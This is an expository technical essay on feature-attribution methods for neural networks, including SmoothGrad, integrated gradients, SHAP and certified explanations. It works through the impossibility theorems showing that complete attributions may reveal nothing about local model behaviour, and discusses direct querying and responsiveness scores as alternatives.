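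Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small networks trained on simulated data, the finances of 10,503 Polish companies and 12,330 online shopping sessions. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations with about 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer samples to become stable. These datasets have at most 15 features, whereas a photograph can have 150,528 values. C-LIME would then need at least that many copies for the fit to have a unique solution, while SmoothGrad gets every derivative from each backward pass. Fitting a line to the outputs can still be more precise than averaging gradients. On the ripple function with $\sigma = 0.003$, the slope of a line fitted to 50 outputs has a standard error of about 0.33, a third of SmoothGrad's, because the ripple disturbs the gradients much more than the outputs.

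### No fit is best in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this view to eight methods. Each one looks for a simple function $g$ that is close to the model on altered copies of the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(F, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$, and the loss $\ell$ compares either outputs or gradients.

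| Method | Altered copies | Compared quantity |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Gradient map | Gaussian noise shrinking to nothing | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| IG, zero baseline | Dimmed by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Dimmed by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Features switched off | Outputs |

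KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a linear model. Some of these methods are local only in a loose sense, since integrated gradients (IG) uses copies of the image that range all the way to black.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error of the best simple function over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. This is because any simple function has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. The second neighbourhood may be far from the picture, so the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that works well at every distance a user cares about.

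How much the theorem matters also depends on the loss. The line $g(x) = x$ differs from the ripple function by at most 0.01 in output, so a user who wants to predict outputs has little to worry about, but the slopes differ by up to 10.

Han and colleagues used several methods to explain 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 health and economic measures, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, IG, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the gradient map did best. Which method does best therefore depends partly on how the features are altered, as in deletion tests.

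For continuous data such as pixel values, they recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, which favours SmoothGrad over ordinary IG. That is too strong as general advice, because a user may well want to know how much a pixel contributed to the output. IG measures this by dividing up the output, which is why it returns $w_i x_i$ for a linear model. The better lesson from their work is to state the neighbourhood before choosing the method.

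Stating the neighbourhood may not be enough to make an explanation informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that users learn nothing new about a model from common local explanations unless they can assume that the model is simple or robust. Smoothing justifies such an assumption only for the smoothed function $F_\sigma$.

### Local Path Integration

Path methods can also use a neighbourhood. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues take their baselines from training images that the network treats like the input. Like Akhtar and Jalwana, they want the network to apply the same linear rule at the baseline as at the input.

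The procedure has two stages. Once per network, a program

1. runs all training images through the network and collects their logits,
2. groups the logits into a few clusters, which serve as neighbourhoods (nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34), and
3. divides each neighbourhood into smaller clusters and keeps the image nearest the centre of each, with a weight for the cluster's size.

To explain a picture, the program uses the picture's logits to find its neighbourhood, draws baselines from the stored images in that neighbourhood, and computes one gradient at a random point on the line between each baseline and the picture. Apart from the restriction on baselines, the method is the same as expected gradients.

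These neighbourhoods cover much more than a small region around the picture. With seven clusters, a neighbourhood holds the equivalent of about 140 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two photographs with similar logits can differ in almost every pixel, and the line between them will usually cross many of the network's linear regions.

The argument would have a gap even if the path stayed in one region. In that case the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and Yang and colleagues drop the second factor as if it were the same for every pixel. In their example, the output in one region is $3x_1 + x_2$. For the input $(1.5,\,1.5)$ and the nearby baseline $(1.4,\,1.1)$, the attributions are $(0.3,\,0.4)$, so the feature with the smaller weight ranks higher.

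The method was tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 20 gradients per map for each path method. Better maps have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Gradient map | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
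| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Local Path Integration has the best insertion scores and the best deletion score on VGG-16. Yang and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats all related methods, but on ResNet-34 the plain gradient map has a much better deletion score. On that network, the insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.312 for the gradient map and 0.290 for Local Path Integration.

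Expected gradients offers the fairest test of the neighbourhoods, because it differs mainly in drawing its baselines from all training images. On ResNet-34, the neighbourhood method improves on it by 0.021 in insertion and 0.002 in deletion. The method does save computation, since it scored better with five baselines than expected gradients did with 20. It is better understood as a way to choose informative baselines than as a description of local behaviour.

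### What stability guarantees certify

Averaging over noise can also yield proofs that a prediction is stable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) replaces a classifier with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no change to the input below a certain length can alter the result, because a small change barely affects the distribution of noisy copies.

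Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the vote to each pixel of a saliency map. A program computes maps for many noisy copies and records for each pixel whether it is in the top $K$ per cent. If more than a share $\tau$ of the maps agree, the program certifies the pixel as important or unimportant, and otherwise it abstains. A certified label cannot change under any alteration shorter than

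$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the program only samples the noise. Earlier certificates, including one for a variant of SmoothGrad, covered only a summary for the whole picture, such as the overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after a change.

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. A perturbation of that length can change one pixel value by about 25 grey levels, or 1,000 pixel values by less than one level each. Changing every value by 8 levels, the limit in Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks, gives a perturbation of length about 12, over a hundred times the certified radius.

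Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet networks and found that layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE offered the best balance of certified pixels, localisation and faithfulness. They measured localisation and faithfulness separately from certification because a method that always marks the centre of the image would get a certificate for every pixel, whatever the network does.

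Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify the stability of the prediction rather than of the map. They divide an image into 196 patches, keep the quarter that a method ranks highest and blank out the rest. The explanation is stable if the network's prediction stays the same when they restore some of the blanked patches. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but predicted "coral reef" after they restored three more.

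Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction survives the return of up to $r$ random patches. A program estimates it by trying random additions. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

trials, or 738 for $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, however many patches there are. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than IG and another gradient-based method, and all of them beat a random selection.

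The paper also offers a certificate for "hard" stability, in which no addition may change the prediction. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, it requires 59 random additions in a row to leave the prediction unchanged. But this shows only that probably at most 5% of additions change the prediction. There are 529,544 ways to return up to three of the 147 missing patches, and 59 trials would almost certainly miss a single harmful one. The certificates also describe the network's behaviour on mostly blank pictures, where ResNet-50 is subject to the missingness bias that Jain, Salman and colleagues found.

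Other researchers certify a region around the input. According to Anani and colleagues, Dhurandhar and others (2024) reverse the usual order by starting from an explanation and enlarging the region for as long as the explanation keeps a required level of fidelity. This comes closest to a guarantee about local behaviour, since the user learns how far the explanation applies. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents EVA, an attribution method that uses verified perturbation analysis to bound a network's output for every input in a region instead of sampling some of them. In Fel's tests with users, attribution maps helped them find biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding the models in complex ones.

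## A proof that complete attributions can say nothing about local behaviour

Models A and B each have a single feature, and we explain both at the input 1 from the baseline 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls linearly, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But near the input, A has slope 1 and B has slope −2. Someone who knows the output and the attribution still can't tell whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise or lower the output.

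Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that every complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP, has this problem, however many features the model has. Their proof shows that these methods can be no better than random guessing on questions about local behaviour.

### What the user wants to know

The theorem is about precise questions of how the output changes when feature $j$ of an input $x$ moves between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$, for a fixed radius $\delta$. One question is whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, which a person who was refused a loan might ask about their income. Another is whether the output changes by more than a set amount, which matters to an engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark.

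The user sees only the attributions $a$ and answers by some rule. Let $h(a)$ be the probability that the rule answers "falls". Two numbers from medical testing measure how well the rule works:

$$\mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \text{ falls}} h(a_f), \qquad \mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \text{ rises}} \big(1 - h(a_f)\big).$$

Sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of the same name) is the chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one. Both are worst-case values over all models the user considers possible. A perfect rule scores 1 on each. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" with probability $p$ gets a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, so the two always add up to 1 under random guessing.

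For a complete and linear method, the theorem is that

$$\mathrm{Sens} + \mathrm{Spec} \le 1$$

for every possible rule. It rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, or if the method averages over many baselines, some of their weight does. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise-linear functions such as A and B. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and large ones can represent very complicated functions of this kind, so the second assumption is a mild one.

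### Fitting any attribution to any local behaviour

Suppose a rising model and a falling model have the same attributions $a$. The rule can't distinguish them, so its sensitivity is at most $h(a)$ and its specificity is at most $1 - h(a)$. Their sum is therefore at most 1. The rest of the proof shows that such pairs exist.

They already exist among additive models, which are sums of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and the rule about unused features fix the attributions of any model that depends on one feature. Linearity extends this to sums, so that

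$$a_j = g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j).$$

The attribution depends only on the values of $g_j$ at the input and the baseline. We can therefore choose any shape for $g_j$ inside the neighbourhood, set its value at the baseline to $g_j(x_j) - a_j$, and connect that point to the edge of the neighbourhood with a straight line. Model B is built this way, with a slope of −2, a radius of 0.25 and an attribution of 1. Starting the line at −99 instead of 0 gives an attribution of 100 with the same local behaviour.

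SHAP usually compares the input with a distribution of baselines, which can distinguish model A from model B. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has an average output of 0.5 and gets an attribution of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while B has an average of 0.875 and gets only 0.125. But a model C that stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, climbs to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls like B also has an average output of 0.5, so SHAP gives it the same attribution as A. IG from the baseline 0 gives both A and C an attribution of 1, so a user who computed both attributions still couldn't tell which model falls.

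We also cannot tell from an IG attribution whether the output reacts at all to a small change in a feature. If the output of a one-feature model rises to 1 at $x = 0.8$ and returns to 0 at $x = 1$, the feature's IG attribution is zero, although the slope at the input is −5.

The theorem shows how little a user can conclude from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. The two axioms do not conflict, since IG satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

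One response to the theorem is to drop its axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024), which presents an attribution method for large models, cites the theorem as a main reason for making the method neither complete nor linear. The theorem therefore does not apply to the method, but this is no evidence that the method does better, since random attributions are neither complete nor linear either.

### Smaller neighbourhoods

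Considering only small changes to the input doesn't solve the problem for IG and SHAP, even though a smooth function looks like a straight line from close up. A smaller neighbourhood leaves more room outside it in which to adjust the model. For example, suppose a model rises linearly to 1.02 at $x = 0.99$ and then falls with slope −2. On a plot it is almost indistinguishable from model A, apart from a small hook at the end. Its IG attribution is still 1, but within 0.01 of the input its output falls as $x$ increases.

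The gradient describes the local behaviour of both models correctly. It is 1 for model A and −2 for the model with the hook, because it depends only on how the model behaves immediately around the input. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer questions about local behaviour correctly if the radius is small enough.

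How small the radius must be depends on the model, however, and in their proof they choose it using the model's derivative. The ripple function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of 11 at $x = 0$, but from there the output rises only up to $x \approx 0.0017$. A user who sees only the gradient doesn't know that the radius is so small.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* comes to a more negative conclusion about gradients because its radius cannot depend on the model. It defines an explanation as informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, the explanation rules out some pattern of predictions on that sample that the prediction alone would have allowed. Gradients are never informative for the class of all differentiable functions. Given any finite sample, one can change a function in a tiny region around the explained input so that it has the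 required gradient there, without changing its output at any sampled point. One can do the same with functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, so knowing that a model is almost linear isn't enough to make gradients informative. More explanations don't help either, because one can repeat the change at any finite number of inputs.

Gradients become informative when the user knows limits on both their size and how fast they change. If the gradient can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a slope of $s$ at the input keeps its sign for a distance of at least $s/\beta$. For the ripple function, the slope is 11 and $\beta$ is 10,000, so the function is guaranteed to rise over a distance of $11/10{,}000 = 0.0011$. The gradient alone could not provide this guarantee about local behaviour.

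SHAP needs a similar restriction, even though it uses the model's output far from the input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not when the depth is unlimited. It remains uninformative for additive models built from arbitrarily deep trees, even though it recovers the contribution of each part of an additive model exactly. A deep tree can change its value anywhere, so the contribution at a nearby input can't be inferred from the contribution at this one. The paper covers tabular data and leaves images to later work, but its argument about gradients doesn't depend on what the input numbers represent.

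### Are trained networks this awkward?

One objection is that nobody trains model C. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over a class of models, so one problematic pair of models is enough to make their sum 1 or less. A rule could fail this standard even if it worked for nearly every network in use. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is a worst-case result and that trained networks may be better behaved.

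IG can also mislead a user about ordinary functions that nobody constructed with IG in mind. For $f(x) = \sin(2\pi x)$ with the baseline 0, IG gives the input $x$ an attribution of $\sin(2\pi x)$. Between 0.25 and 0.5 this is positive while the output falls, and between 0.75 and 1 it is negative while the output rises. The attribution's sign is thus the opposite of the slope's sign for half of all inputs between 0 and 1.

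Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks, using tabular and image data. Anyone with access to a network can check its local behaviour, but not which pixels it "used", so the tests needed no human outlines or deleted pixels. They reported ROC curves, which plot how often a rule correctly detects a behaviour against how often it raises a false alarm, for every cut-off. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and IG and SHAP often came close to it. These results are better evidence about practice than the theorem, because they come from trained networks and real inputs. But the paper reports only the curves, not the areas under them, so it is hard to say how much better one method is than another.

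There is also a mathematical version of the objection. Suppose a one-feature model rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 1, and its second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. By Taylor's theorem, its slope at the input is then at least

$$1 - \frac{M}{2}.$$

If $M$ is below 2, an attribution of 1 guarantees that the output is rising at the input. This guarantee does not cover Model B, which has no finite $M$ because its slope jumps from 2 to −2 at the peak.

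Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a version for many features. They show that any complete and linear method that respects the rule about unused features gives

$$a = \nabla F(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature, $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature of the model, and $L$ limits how strongly the attributions can react to a change in the model. For a linear model, $M$ is zero, and the attributions are exactly the gradient times the distance from the baseline. For a nearly linear model they are close to it, and IG then does carry information about local behaviour.

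The objection is right in principle but hard to use for photographs. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, $d/2$ is more than 75,000, so the curvature would have to be tiny for the bound to guarantee anything. A loose bound doesn't prove that the remainder is large, but the manipulated maps of Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues and the rapidly changing gradients of vision transformers suggest that image networks are far from linear. Someone who looks at a saliency map also usually has no estimate of $M$.

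Good training also doesn't single out one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies features that carry nearly the same information, so that equally good models can differ in which of two features matters more. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change between models, so it can't also be stable across them and still decide every pair of features. The Lean proof checker has verified the four-line proof. The result compares different models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study the behaviour of one, but it weakens the hope that accuracy on real data will settle what the attributions should be.

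### Dividing an output and predicting a change

A defender of IG could accept all of this and still raise the best objection, which is that IG was never meant to predict local changes. Sarpong and Commey point out that most additive methods are designed to divide the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline among the features. For model B that difference is 1 and there is only one feature, so an attribution of 1 is correct, but it is a mistake to read it as a slope.

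For some questions, the division is all the user needs. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff asked why a network's estimate for 2022 was warmer than its estimate for the nineteenth century. The theorem has no bearing on their map, because they did not need to know how the estimate would change if the Himalayas warmed by another tenth of a degree.

But people often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* gives the example of a doctor who reads a patient's SHAP values as a guide to how the patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The definition of SHAP does not support this reading, which is a claim about the model at other inputs. The paper accepts that such explanations are still useful for finding bugs or exploring data, where a wrong guess does little harm. In medicine or lending, anyone who defends IG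 by appealing to its purpose should also warn the people reading the map, because a coloured picture labelled "importance" does not warn them.

A user with a local question could also move the baseline into the neighbourhood. With the baseline at 0.9, model B's output falls from 1.2 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so IG gives −0.2, which has the right sign. The theorem no longer applies, because its first assumption requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood. However, with one feature, this version of IG is just the difference between two model outputs, so the user might as well compute that directly.

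### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Once the user has stated a question about local behaviour, a program can evaluate the model at many points near the input. Model B outputs 1.2 at 0.9, 1.0 at the input and 0.8 at 1.1. The output therefore seems to be falling, which no complete attribution from a distant baseline could reveal. The user would still miss a narrow spike between the sampled points, so direct querying also needs either an assumption about how fast the output can change or enough random samples to make a missed spike unlikely.

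The method needs a lot of computation when several features can change together, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With just two values per feature, ten features give 1,024 combinations and twenty give over a million. Changing one feature at a time takes much less computation but can miss effects that appear only when features change together. For example, at the input $(0.5,\, 0.5)$, lowering either feature alone doesn't change $\max(x_1, x_2)$, but lowering both does.

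Even the faster version is slow for photographs. Testing five values for each of 150,528 colour values takes about 750,000 runs of the network, compared with one backward pass for a gradient map or a few hundred for IG. Dividing the picture into 196 patches reduces this to 980 runs, which is practical. However, the altered pictures are then content-blind perturbations again, and for a large radius the network's outputs may reflect how strange the pictures look. A small radius mostly avoids this problem, but the results then apply only to small changes.

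Estimating a proportion can take far less computation than establishing a guarantee. The share of random changes that lower the output by a given amount is a single number, so the sample needed to estimate it doesn't grow with the number of features, as is also true of the stability rate of Jin, Xue and colleagues.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for people whom a model has refused credit. A feature's score is the share of feasible changes to it that would turn the refusal into an approval. Changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, are excluded, and the method also adjusts other features that have to change at the same time.

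One of their toy models shows why attributions are a poor substitute. It approves applicants only if they are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. Consider an applicant who is over 60 and has less than that saved. The model approves 25% of people in the example's data, so this applicant's output of 0 is 0.25 below the average. SHAP splits that difference equally, attributing −0.125 to age and −0.125 to savings. The applicant would reasonably conclude that saving more might help, even though the model refuses everyone over 60 and the responsiveness score for savings is therefore zero.

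Cheon and colleagues found the same pattern with a model trained on real credit data. For one rejected applicant, the four features with the largest SHAP scores were a history of late payments, credit utilisation, age and number of dependents. The applicant couldn't change three of them, and no feasible change to credit utilisation would have led to approval. The responsiveness scores instead pointed to monthly income and the number of credit lines. Every feasible change to the number of credit lines would have reversed the decision.

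All of this assumes that the person asking can run the model freely. An applicant or a patient usually can't, and has to rely on the company's explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied whether outsiders could check such explanations by pooling the predictions and explanations they had received and testing them for consistency. They found that this can take a very large number of queries when the inputs have many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are, and in complex cases the recipients may be unable to rule out that the provider made them up.
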